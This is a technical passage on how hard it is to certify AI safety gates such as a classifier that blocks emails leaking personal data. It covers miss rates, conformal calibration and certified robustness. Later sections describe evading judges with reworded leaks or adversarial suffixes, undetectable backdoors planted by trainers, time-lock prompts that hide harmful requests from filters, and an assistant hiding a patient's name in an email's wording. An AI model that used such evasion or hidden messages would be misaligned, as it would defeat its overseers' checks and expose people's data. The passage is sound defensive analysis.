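Developers often summarise the whole curve in one number, the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating email scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ray's synthetic classifier has an AUC of about 0.96.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still be useless as a gate. For example, two classifiers could each have an AUC of 0.95. The first gives leaks the same spread of scores as the highest-scoring tenth of harmless emails. The second scores 90% of leaks above every harmless email, but gives the other 10% the same spread of scores as harmless emails overall. To miss only 1% of leaks, the first has to block about 10% of harmless emails. The second has to catch nine tenths of the leaks that score like harmless emails, so it also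 blocks 90% of harmless emails.

Real models show similar gaps. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, three of the language models Ray tested had an AUC of 0.92. With thresholds set to keep misses under 10%, one blocked 25% of the harmless instructions, and the other two blocked 54% and 56%. These percentages are rough because the benchmark supplied only 17 harmless instructions.

AUC also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, even though the error rates at a fixed threshold change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied this in probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose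 from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one, while AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. AUC-based checks adapted from an earlier benchmark found no problem in any of the 18. Most of these shifts made the probe stricter, but a shift the other way would let more violations through, and AUC would not reveal it either. A model update therefore requires measuring the error rates at the threshold again.

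Error rates should come from counting decisions under the rule the gate will run. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) traced a set of published error rates to code that interpolated between points on the curve. For one classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the published false-positive rate was 50%, but a direct count gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. Counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations.

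A threshold of 0.5 may not suit the task. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) reports that people use it by default without checking. Ray recommends stating a requirement as a point on the curve, for example a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% of harmless actions blocked. A vendor can meet or fail such a requirement, whereas "AUC above 0.9" leaves both rates unspecified.

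### How many violating emails a test needs

Suppose testers fix the threshold, run *n* violating emails through the classifier and find no misses. If the true miss rate is β and the emails are independent draws from the right population, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − β)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of β at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − β)^*n* = 0.05, so β = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

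If the classifier misses none of 300 emails, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.99%. Testers need 29,956 emails with no misses to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and a team that wants to allow for one miss and still claim a bound of 1% needs 473 emails.

These must all be *violating* emails, which are usually rare. If 5% of the emails to unapproved recipients contain personal data, as in the earlier example, people must read about 6,000 to find 300 violations and about 600,000 to find 30,000. At a minute per email, reading 600,000 takes 10,000 hours. Smaller tests leave wide margins of error; the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's two-stage gate was measured on 52 commands, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

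Repeated attempts raise the requirement further. If the classifier misses 1% of violating attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.25% per attempt, and supporting that claim takes about 1,200 tests with no misses.

The bound also assumes that the labels are right. If labellers overlook a leak, they mark it compliant, so it never counts as a miss. If labellers and the classifier tend to overlook the same subtle cases, such as the case of the tenant upstairs, the measured rate will be too low no matter how large the sample is.

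### The limits of testing for rare failures

Aviation engineers met the same arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing could support such a figure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, they derived

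Pr[no failure in the next *t* hours] = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* = *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, and it needs 10⁹ failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running another 10⁹. Likewise, if the email gate's classifier has caught 300 violating emails without a miss, the odds are roughly even that it will miss at least one of the next 300 violating emails.

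An observer with a strong prior belief in the system can reach the target sooner, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which engineers want a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours and are prepared to test for 10³. They found that the engineers essentially need to believe in the 10⁶ figure before they start. A developer's good record helps only modestly. After five successes in five projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of a sixth at 6/7.

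Finding and fixing failures has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the total test time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. The common faults turn up early, and the rest take longer to find because they are rare. Retraining a classifier on its misses probably has diminishing returns too. It also produces a new classifier, which may miss emails that the old one caught, so clean results from before the retraining are weaker evidence about the new classifier.

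In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the test program recognises a wrong answer. For example, a team that has a language model write 30,000 leaky emails overnight has enough emails for a bound of 1 in 10,000, but the bound applies to the kind of emails that the language model writes. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

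Developers of ordinary software can also support a claim of a very low failure rate by arguing, from proofs and careful construction, that the program probably contains no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this argument doesn't work for learned models, because their failures are too easy to find. That seems right for a judgement like "contains personal data", which nobody can specify exactly. So the evidence for a classifier's miss rate has to come mostly from labelled examples, and most teams won't be able to support claims much below 1 in 1,000.

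### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

The tests described so far start from a threshold and estimate its miss rate. *Conformal risk control*, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, starts from the miss rate that the team will tolerate and computes a threshold. It needs no assumption about how the classifier works or what shape the distribution of scores has. For the email gate it goes as follows:

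1. Collect *n* violating emails of the kind the gate will meet and record their scores. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Choose a limit τ on the miss rate.
3. For each possible threshold θ, count *M*(θ), the number of calibration emails that score below θ and would therefore get through.
4. Keep the thresholds for which (*M*(θ) + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ τ, and use the highest of them, since it blocks the least harmless mail. If there are none, block everything.

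With 99 calibration emails and a limit of 5%, the fraction is at most 5% as long as *M*(θ) is 4 or less. The gate therefore uses the fifth-lowest score as its threshold. In general, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)τ rounded down.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next violating email as a miss. The observed miss rate at the chosen threshold is 4/99, or 4.04%, and the correction raises it to 5/100, or 5%. The correction is severe on a small calibration set but becomes negligible as the set grows.

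The method relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one stays the same under any reordering. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) gives this definition and applies conformal risk control to controllers generated from written requirements. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If the 99 calibration emails and the next violating email are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new email is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when they are ranked by score. It gets through only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score, which would put it in one of the five lowest places, so the chance is 5/100. Equal scores can only lower this chance, because the gate blocks an email that scores exactly θ.

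The bound is therefore

E[β(θ̂)] ≤ τ,

where θ̂ is the computed threshold and E is an average over calibration sets that the team might have drawn. The general method covers any bounded loss that never rises as the gate becomes stricter, so a team could count a leak of 500 records as worse than a leak of one. It can leave part of the permitted error unused, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes procedures that use some of the remainder.

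Limiting the risk of a leak over a whole task requires a much stricter limit for each step. Suppose the assistant takes up to *H* = 20 steps and the team wants at most a δ = 5% chance that any of them leaks. The chance of at least one leak is no greater than the sum of the steps' individual chances, whether or not the steps are independent. Ray therefore sets τ = δ/*H* = 0.05/20 = 0.25%. For any threshold to qualify, (*n* + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, where *n* is the number of violating examples, so *n* must be at least 399. With 398 examples, the product is 0.9975, which rounds down to 0, and the only rule the method certifies is to block every email to an unapproved recipient.

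The table shows the minimum number of violating examples the method needs to certify anything less drastic, alongside the number of clean tests needed for a 95% upper bound at the same level.

| Limit on the miss rate | Conformal risk control | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.25% (5% over 20 steps) | 399 | 1,197 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

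At the minimum size, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring violation, so one odd example can make the gate block most harmless mail.

Ray also describes calibrating on whole tasks, which avoids dividing by 20. Each recorded task counts as one example, and as a miss if any violation in it scores below θ. A 5% limit then needs only 19 tasks. But people have to label every step of each task. The recorded tasks must also be exchangeable with future ones, which is doubtful if blocking one email changes what the assistant tries next.

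### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray tried the method on 23 *judges*, mostly language models that rate a proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. The test set had 132 items from AgentDojo: 97 user requests, counted as compliant, and 35 attackers' goals, counted as violations. The judges saw only the wording of each instruction, without the conversation or documents around it. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. No judge was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an AUC of 0.813. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would have taken between 269 and 1,977 items, so the judges can't be ranked from these results.

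For the calibration test, Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time setting thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other. At a 5% limit, every judge blocked every item.

Each half contains too few violations for even a flawless judge to have received a different threshold. Half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, and the method needs at least 19 for a 5% limit. With 18, (*n* + 1)τ is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to 0. Ray acknowledges that the result comes from the shortage of violations and calls such rules vacuous.

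The 10% limit is more informative. For a half with 17 or 18 violations, (*n* + 1)τ is 1.8 or 1.9, so the threshold is the judge's lowest score for any violation in that half. Gemma-2-9B then missed 1.0% of the violations in the other half and blocked 78% of the compliant requests (95% interval 66% to 90%). A few of the attackers' goals read like ordinary requests and get low scores, and a threshold low enough to catch them also blocks most of the compliant requests. If all the scores were different, the expected miss rate would be about 5%, so the 1.0% suggests that several violations share the lowest scores.

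Ray reports an upper bound of 2.1% on the miss rate, but describes the exercise as a check on this dataset and does not claim that it certifies a deployed gate. For a fixed threshold and a wider population, catching 35 out of 35 violations would support an upper bound of only about 8%. With the limit set at 20%, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper bound was 26.4%, so it did not clearly meet even this generous limit.

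A judge that separates violations from compliant calls more clearly can keep misses low while blocking far fewer compliant calls. On the 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.98, and at a 10% limit on misses it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. That set was small and probably easier than real traffic, but it shows that the 78% blocking rate is specific to one judge on one benchmark. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which calibrates a monitor on missed detections, also found high false-alarm rates when it held misses low. According to the paper, no existing monitoring tool for language models guaranteed a limit on misses, and a well-known alternative controls only false alarms, so a buyer offered a monitor with "guaranteed error rates" should check whether the guarantee covers misses or false alarms.

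### What the limit averages over

The conformal limit holds on average over both the calibration sets a team could have collected and the violating emails that arrive afterwards. A team has only one calibration set, so its threshold may be worse than average. A limit of 0.25% requires at least 399 examples. With that minimum, if the scores are independent draws without ties, the chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above *x* is (1 − *x*)^399. For *x* = 0.25% this is 37%, so more than a third of teams that follow the procedure correctly will run a gate that misses more than 0.25% of violating emails. One in twenty will have a miss rate above 0.75%. With 3,999 examples, the one-in-twenty figure falls to 0.39%.

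Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this scatter when they applied the method to images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. A team that needs assurance about the one threshold it has installed should test that threshold on fresh violations and use the larger numbers in the right-hand column of the table.

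The average can also hide a group of emails on which the classifier does badly. If a tenth of all leaks concern medical matters, the gate can miss half of those, catch every other leak and still meet a 5% limit. A separate 5% limit for medical leaks needs its own calibration set, with at least 19 medical examples.

The limit does not guarantee anything about a single email. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will either always block it or always pass it, so a 5% miss rate doesn't mean that a particular leak has a 95% chance of being stopped. The miss rate also differs from the share of sent emails that contain a leak, which also depends on how many violations the assistant proposes. If violating emails become twice as common but are still of the same kind, the limit still holds, but the number of leaks doubles.

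The limit on the miss rate no longer applies if the emails become different in kind from those in the calibration set. A limit calibrated on last year's business letters does not cover this year's chat messages. Four hundred test emails generated from 20 templates are also much weaker evidence than 400 separate ones, because the next real leak will not come from any of the templates. Someone who wants a leak to get through can also reword it until it scores low, which makes it a different kind of email from those in the calibration set.

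## Bounding what deliberate manipulation can do

A miss rate is an average over the violating emails that happen to arrive, but someone who wants a leak to get through can choose which email to send. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of violating emails, and an attacker tests 100 wordings of the same leak on a copy of it. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker then sends only a wording that passed, so the gate's log contains no record of the others.

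The conformal limit doesn't cover an email picked for its low score, and a larger calibration set would only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate for emails that nobody has tampered with. To bound the risk from an attacker, an engineer has to know how much the attacker can change the classifier's input and the most that a change of that size can raise the miss rate.

### The robustness margin

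Ray puts this into a definition. Let *z* be the text or record that the classifier reads. The attacker knows the scoring function and the threshold, and may replace *z* with any *z*′ within a distance ρ of it, for example by inserting at most ρ tokens. The proposed action stays the same, and so does the fact that it breaks the rule. The *robustness margin* at threshold θ is the largest rise in the miss rate that such changes can cause:

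η(ρ; θ) = sup Pr[*s*(*z*′) < θ | the action breaks the rule] − β(θ),

where the supremum runs over all the attacker's ways of choosing *z*′. Calibration picks the threshold from data, so nobody knows in advance which θ the gate will use. Ray therefore also takes the largest margin over all thresholds and writes it η̄(ρ).

To keep the chance of a leak over *H* steps to at most δ, the team calibrates the miss rate at each step to δ/*H*, as before. An attacker with budget ρ can raise that rate to at most δ/*H* + η̄(ρ), and adding up the steps gives

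Pr[at least one leak] ≤ *H* · (δ/*H* + η̄(ρ)) = δ + *H*η̄(ρ).

Like the conformal limit, this holds on average over the calibration sets that the team might have drawn.

With a 5% limit and 10 steps, the target is 0.005 per step. If someone has verified that the margin is at most 0.002, the bound under attack is 0.05 + 10 × 0.002, or 7%. The team can restore the 5% bound by calibrating to 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003 instead. That raises the minimum number of violating examples from 199 to 333, and the gate will block more harmless mail. With Ray's synthetic classifier, the false-block rate would rise from 53% to 60%.

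With a margin of 0.2, the same sum comes to 2.05, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The corrected target would be negative, leaving blocking everything as the only option. The true risk could still be high. If every step is a violation, the attacker achieves the full margin each time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.205)^10, or about 90%.

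Calibration can therefore absorb an attack only if the margin is smaller than δ/*H*, which is half a percentage point in this example. A gate that allows no misses has to block every email with a score that a disguised violation can receive. If disguised violations can receive any score that harmless emails receive, the gate has to block all the harmless emails too.

### Why attack tests give only a lower bound

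The fixed suffix that raised the miss rates of 8 of Ray's 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points gives an idea of how large real margins are. These are some of the individual results:

| Judge | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Nova-Pro | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 80% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 29% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 14% |

With only 35 violations, chance could explain the changes for the last two judges but not the first three. Each of those three changes is far above the half percentage point that a 10-step task can tolerate.

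A buyer might conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 has no margin to worry about, but the test can't support that. The margin is a maximum over every change within the budget, so any single change that someone tries can only show that the margin is *at least* so large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^80 suffixes of 16 tokens, and Ray tried one. In a secondary test, Ray picked the best of several templates against Claude Opus 4.5 and its miss rate rose by 0.28. (That figure comes from 25 violations that the judge had already flagged, with a threshold chosen on the same cases, so it doesn't carry over to violations in general.)

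Trying more attacks raises the lower bound but never supplies the upper bound that the formula requires. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that testing an image classifier's defence can show only that a specific attack failed, and that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had survived testing. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) describes how, soon after a leading conference announced the defence papers it had accepted that year, other researchers reported that many of the defences were inadequate.

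Even the lower bound can be unreliable if a language model judges whether each attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that such judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. Ray's test avoids this problem because the labels came with the benchmark.

### Certificates against small changes

An upper bound needs a proof that covers every change within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. A classifier is *certifiably robust* at an input if there is a proof that no change smaller than a stated radius can alter the verdict. Two methods of producing such proofs are practical for large networks.

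*Randomized smoothing*, in the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, works with any classifier *f* whose input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. To classify an input *x*, make many copies, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and run *f* on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns whichever verdict *f* gives most often. If *f* says "block" on a share *p* of the noisy copies, and *p* is more than one half, the smoothed classifier blocks every input that lies closer to *x* than

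*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

Moving the input by *v* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *v*, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among all classifiers that block a share *p* of the old cloud, the one that blocks the least of the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to *v*, and it still blocks a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*v*‖/σ). This share is more than one half as long as ‖*v*‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so the majority verdict stays the same even in the worst case. This result holds however *f* works.

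Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. This limits the radius even when the classifier gives every sample the same label. If it labels all 1,000 noisy copies "block", the 95% lower bound on *p* is 0.997 and the radius is 2.75σ. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of what the classifier has to recognise.

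The second method limits how fast the score can change. If *L* is a *Lipschitz constant* of the classifier, the score changes by at most *L* times the distance that the input moves. An attacker with budget ρ can therefore lower the score by at most *L*ρ, so an input that scores at least θ + *L*ρ stays blocked. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with one output per class. A change to the input can't alter the predicted class if it is smaller than the gap between the top two outputs divided by (√2*L*).

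They bound *L* by bounding each layer of the network separately and multiplying the results. The product can be very loose. For an ordinarily trained network, it was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant, which would shrink the certified radius by the same factor. They therefore trained the network to keep *L* small relative to the gaps. Taken to the extreme, this training yields a constant function, such as a gate that blocks every email, which no attacker can influence but which is useless.

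Certificates give an upper bound on the miss rate under attack. The evaluator runs the classifier on a sample of violations and counts those it blocks with a certified radius larger than ρ. No attacker with budget ρ can get any of these through, so the miss rate under attack is at most the fraction of the sample not counted, plus an allowance for sampling error.

The results of Cohen and colleagues suggest how tight such a bound might be. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack, and right with a certificate at radius 0.5 on 49%. Its error rate under an attack within that radius was therefore at most 51%, which is 18 percentage points higher than without an attack. At radius 3, the best classifier had a certified accuracy of 12%. For a gate with a 5% limit over 10 steps, the equivalent of the 18-point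 increase would have to be less than half a point.

These radii also cover only very small changes. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel's brightness by 255 on a scale of 0 to 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Sticking a label over part of the picture far exceeds this radius.

### Why free text resists certification

Both methods assume that an attacker would make only small changes to the input. That is a reasonable starting point for photographs, because an image with slightly altered pixels looks the same to a person. Emails have no comparable measure of distance that tracks meaning. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse what a message says, and a message translated into Portuguese still leaks the same data even though every word has changed. An attacker trying to get personal data past a classifier doesn't need to keep the text similar, as long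 as the recipient can still identify the patient.

There is also no obvious way to add a little noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by deleting random parts of the text instead and combining the verdicts on what remains, but the paper reports that ordinary language models behave much less consistently on text with many gaps. Even where the method works, its certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and rewriting the whole message exceeds any such limit.

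A certificate for text can therefore be correct but cover few of the attacks that matter. Ray's bound would protect the data rule only if ρ were large enough to include a complete rewording, and nobody has verified a useful margin for a ρ that large.

Numerical fields are easier to work with. The distance between a record with a risk score of 0.46 and one with a score of 0.56 is clear, and an engineer can often say how far off the number might be. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) restricts certification to such records. Its gate reads only *typed* fields, which hold a number or one of a fixed set of values, and ignores any accompanying free text. Text can still influence which action the assistant proposes, but it can't change the gate's verdict on a given record and action.

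### Two checks that pass and a joint check that fails

Typed fields can still be slightly wrong. Delattre and colleagues consider a gate that must decide whether an agent may act on a record returned by a tool. In their example, the record gives its source as "credit check" and a risk score of 0.46, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The rule allows approval for scores up to 0.60 from the credit check, but only up to 0.52 from the sanctions screen. But the source label may be out of date, and the current score may differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

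A careful engineer might test each possibility separately:

| Case | Source | Score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record as received | credit check | 0.46 | 0.60 | allow |
| Score has drifted | credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | allow |
| Source label is wrong | sanctions screen | 0.46 | 0.52 | allow |
| Both | sanctions screen | 0.56 | 0.52 | block |

The record passes both checks, yet the action may still be forbidden. The first check varies the score but keeps the source, and the second varies the source but keeps the score. Neither tests both changes together. Delattre and colleagues use cases like this to prove that separate certificates for the two kinds of error do not combine into a certificate for both.

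The same arithmetic gives the range of scores affected. The joint check fails for any score above 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42. Both separate checks pass for scores up to 0.50, where drift alone would take the score to 0.60. Scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50 therefore pass both separate checks but fail the joint one. The width of this gap, 0.08, is the smaller of the drift (0.10) and the difference between the limits (0.08). If both sources had the same limit, the gap would disappear.

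The remedy is to list every source the record might really have come from and test the worst possible score under each. The gate allows the action only if all the tests pass. This is feasible because the lists are short. With one wrong field allowed, each record in the paper's settings had 8 to 18 possible sources.

Such a gate has to refuse some actions that are fine. A genuine credit check with a score of 0.46 doesn't break the rule, but the gate can't distinguish it from an outdated record of a sanctions screen, so it sends the check to a person. Any gate that is never wrong within the stated limits must also refuse it. In a test on natural traffic from two real datasets, the exact version of CAGE cleared 57% of decisions on card transactions and 46% on computer telemetry without human review.

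Another experiment applied a policy the researchers wrote to the card transactions. Of 10,000 cases, 6,032 looked safe as received but were unsafe for some record within the limits. Applying the rule to the record as received allows all of these by definition, and a 32-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge allowed 92% of them. The exact version of CAGE allowed none. French social housing has a real rule with the same structure, since its income ceilings differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543. The researchers generated 1,773 cases of this kind for the housing rule. An ordinary gate granted all of them, and the exact version of CAGE granted none. The researchers did not measure how often such cases arise in working agents, and they found no documented example when they searched existing systems.

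The certificate applies only within the limits it assumes. To set them, Delattre and colleagues injected faults into the software that assembles records. The faults that the certificate is meant to cover affected one field at a time, and 95% of the numerical errors were below about 0.095, so they set the limit at 0.10. A percentile from accidental faults is weak evidence about what an attacker would do, and they recommend allowing for two wrong fields when manipulation is deliberate. Even without an attacker, records become less accurate as they age. For records about the same card, the 95th percentile of the drift passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds. As the researchers relaxed the limit on a record's age, the share of actions that the whole system wrongly allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, all of it from records outside the certified limits. The certificate also doesn't cover invented identities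 or compromised data sources.

### Certifying a policy and certifying a learned gate

In the risk-score example, the policy is a pair of limits that a program can evaluate, so the certificate applies to the policy itself. If the certificate is valid and the record is within the limits, approving the transaction complies with the policy. Delattre and colleagues call this *policy-certified*.

Often the policy exists only as a set of past decisions. Engineers can then train a gate on those decisions and certify it, using Lipschitz margins or randomized smoothing for the numerical fields. Such a gate is *gate-certified*, meaning that its verdict stays the same for every record within the limits, but that verdict may still be wrong. In the experiment with card transactions and a written policy, every certificate was valid for the learned gate, yet 8.2% of the approvals that the Lipschitz version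 certified were unsafe under the policy for some record within the limits.

The distinction matters more when no program can state the policy. Delattre and colleagues also trained gates on real fraud labels. Under attack, an uncertified gate let through about 48% of the fraud and the Lipschitz version let through 41%, a modest improvement. The Lipschitz version approved 72% of the legitimate transactions. The smoothed version let through only 4.4% of the fraud but approved only 40% of the legitimate transactions. No program can state "contains personal data" either, so the value of any certificate for it would depend on error rates that somebody has to measure on labelled emails.

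### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A team that buys a classifier has to consider attacks by whoever trained it, as well as by people who control its input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every test, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. It can then sell this service to applicants.

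Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A small added routine treats one part of the input as a message and another as a possible signature, and overrides the classifier's verdict if the signature is valid. Without the key needed to produce a valid signature, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as much of cryptography does. A calibration set of any practical size would therefore give the same miss rate for both classifiers. However, someone who reads the model's code might notice the added routine.

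A second construction hides the backdoor from people who have the complete model and its training data. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Detecting this would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof covers particular simple networks with one hidden layer. It is not known whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive.

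These results limit what certification can achieve. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could deliver one that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one but that could be fooled by a small change to any input. So nobody can establish robustness just by inspecting or testing a finished model from an untrusted source.

Randomized smoothing gives only partial protection against a malicious trainer, even though its proof assumes nothing about the original classifier. It neutralises backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trainer can also corrupt the verdicts on a whole neighbourhood of one chosen input. The noisy copies of that input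 then agree on a wrong answer, and smoothing issues a valid certificate for it.

The 2024 paper offers a way to remove some backdoors without finding them, based on an old method for correcting faulty programs. If an addition program gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, the method computes *x* + *y* by picking a random number *u*, having the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and having it add the two results. It repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer. The program only receives random-looking inputs, so errors on particular inputs lose their effect. The same idea works for learned models if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function, but nobody has found such a pattern in whether an email identifies a patient.

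Other defences depend on what the attacker controlled. A client who supplies the data, the algorithm and the random numbers can in principle demand a proof that the trainer used them, but this requires considerably more computation from the trainer and doesn't help when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise. Defenders are better placed if the attacker could only corrupt labels, for instance as a contractor marking training emails. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through labels can't be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The training run had to learn the secret trigger from the labelled examples, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the run and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides could learn simple triggers, but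 neither could learn cryptographically hard ones.

Kaneko's defender needs the model's weights and emails already sorted by whether they trigger the backdoor. A team that has never noticed an attack won't have those emails. The result is still a reason to prefer a classifier trained in-house on purchased labels over a vendor's finished classifier that nobody can check.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

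*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that screens out harmful prompts before they reach the model can work if it runs significantly faster than the model.

The proof relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, which its author can make quickly but which takes anyone else a long and fixed amount of computation to solve. One version asks for the result of squaring a number a great many times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n* each time. Someone who knows the prime factors of *n* has a shortcut, and everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The attack then goes as follows:

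1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. Puzzle and request together look like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts picks each word partly at random. The attacker runs it with the encrypted string in place of the random numbers, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The language model works out which random numbers must have produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

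The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attack needs no puzzle and defeats even slow filters, unless they can break standard cryptography. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for output filters, in which the definition of harm also depends on a hidden message.

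The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that the filter must let through a large variety of innocent prompts. Most importantly, it assumes a model that looks for hidden messages and obeys them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. That is a fair reason for caution, but not evidence that any existing assistant behaves this way. The theorem rules out a proof that a filter much faster than the model is safe for every model, but such a filter may still do well against the models people actually use.

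For the data rule, the most worrying case is an assistant that works with the attacker. The same technique would let it hide a patient's name in the word choices of an email about parking, and a recipient with the key could decode it. We can't expect any classifier that reads the email to give it a high score. The gate can still stop the leak by blocking all mail to unapproved recipients, because the hidden message doesn't change the address.

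## Replacing judged inputs with checkable facts

Deceptive wording can't affect an address check, because the gate looks the address up instead of interpreting it. The more a rule relies on checkable facts like this, the less anyone gains by fooling a classifier. Some classifier judgments can be replaced with a checkable fact, usually a record of where the data came from.

Security engineers worked on this problem in the 1970s and called it integrity. Biba's model, in a 1977 report for the US Air Force, assigns a level of trustworthiness to every program and piece of data. In the strict version, a program may not read data from a level below its own or write to a level above it. In a looser version, it may read anything, but reading lower-level data lowers its own level to match. The strict version would stop an email assistant from opening mail from strangers, while the looser one would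 let it open the mail but not make payments afterwards.

Businesses have to act on orders and invoices that outsiders write. Clark and Wilson proposed in 1987 that untrusted data may become trusted only through a certified procedure, which must either produce valid data or reject the input for every possible input value. A program that reads a typed amount can meet this standard. It turns "1,250.00" into a number and rejects "about twelve hundred", and a reviewer can confirm from the code that every input is either converted to a valid number or rejected.

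To certify a classifier's verdict that an email contains "no personal data", reviewers would have to show that the classifier is right, or declines to answer, for every possible text. A miss rate of 2% falls short of that, and even that rate holds only for the population of emails on which it was measured. Reviewers could certify something weaker, such as that the classifier always returns a number between 0 and 1. This would ensure that the gate receives a valid score, but it wouldn't make the verdict about personal data any more certain.

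### Labels that travel with the data

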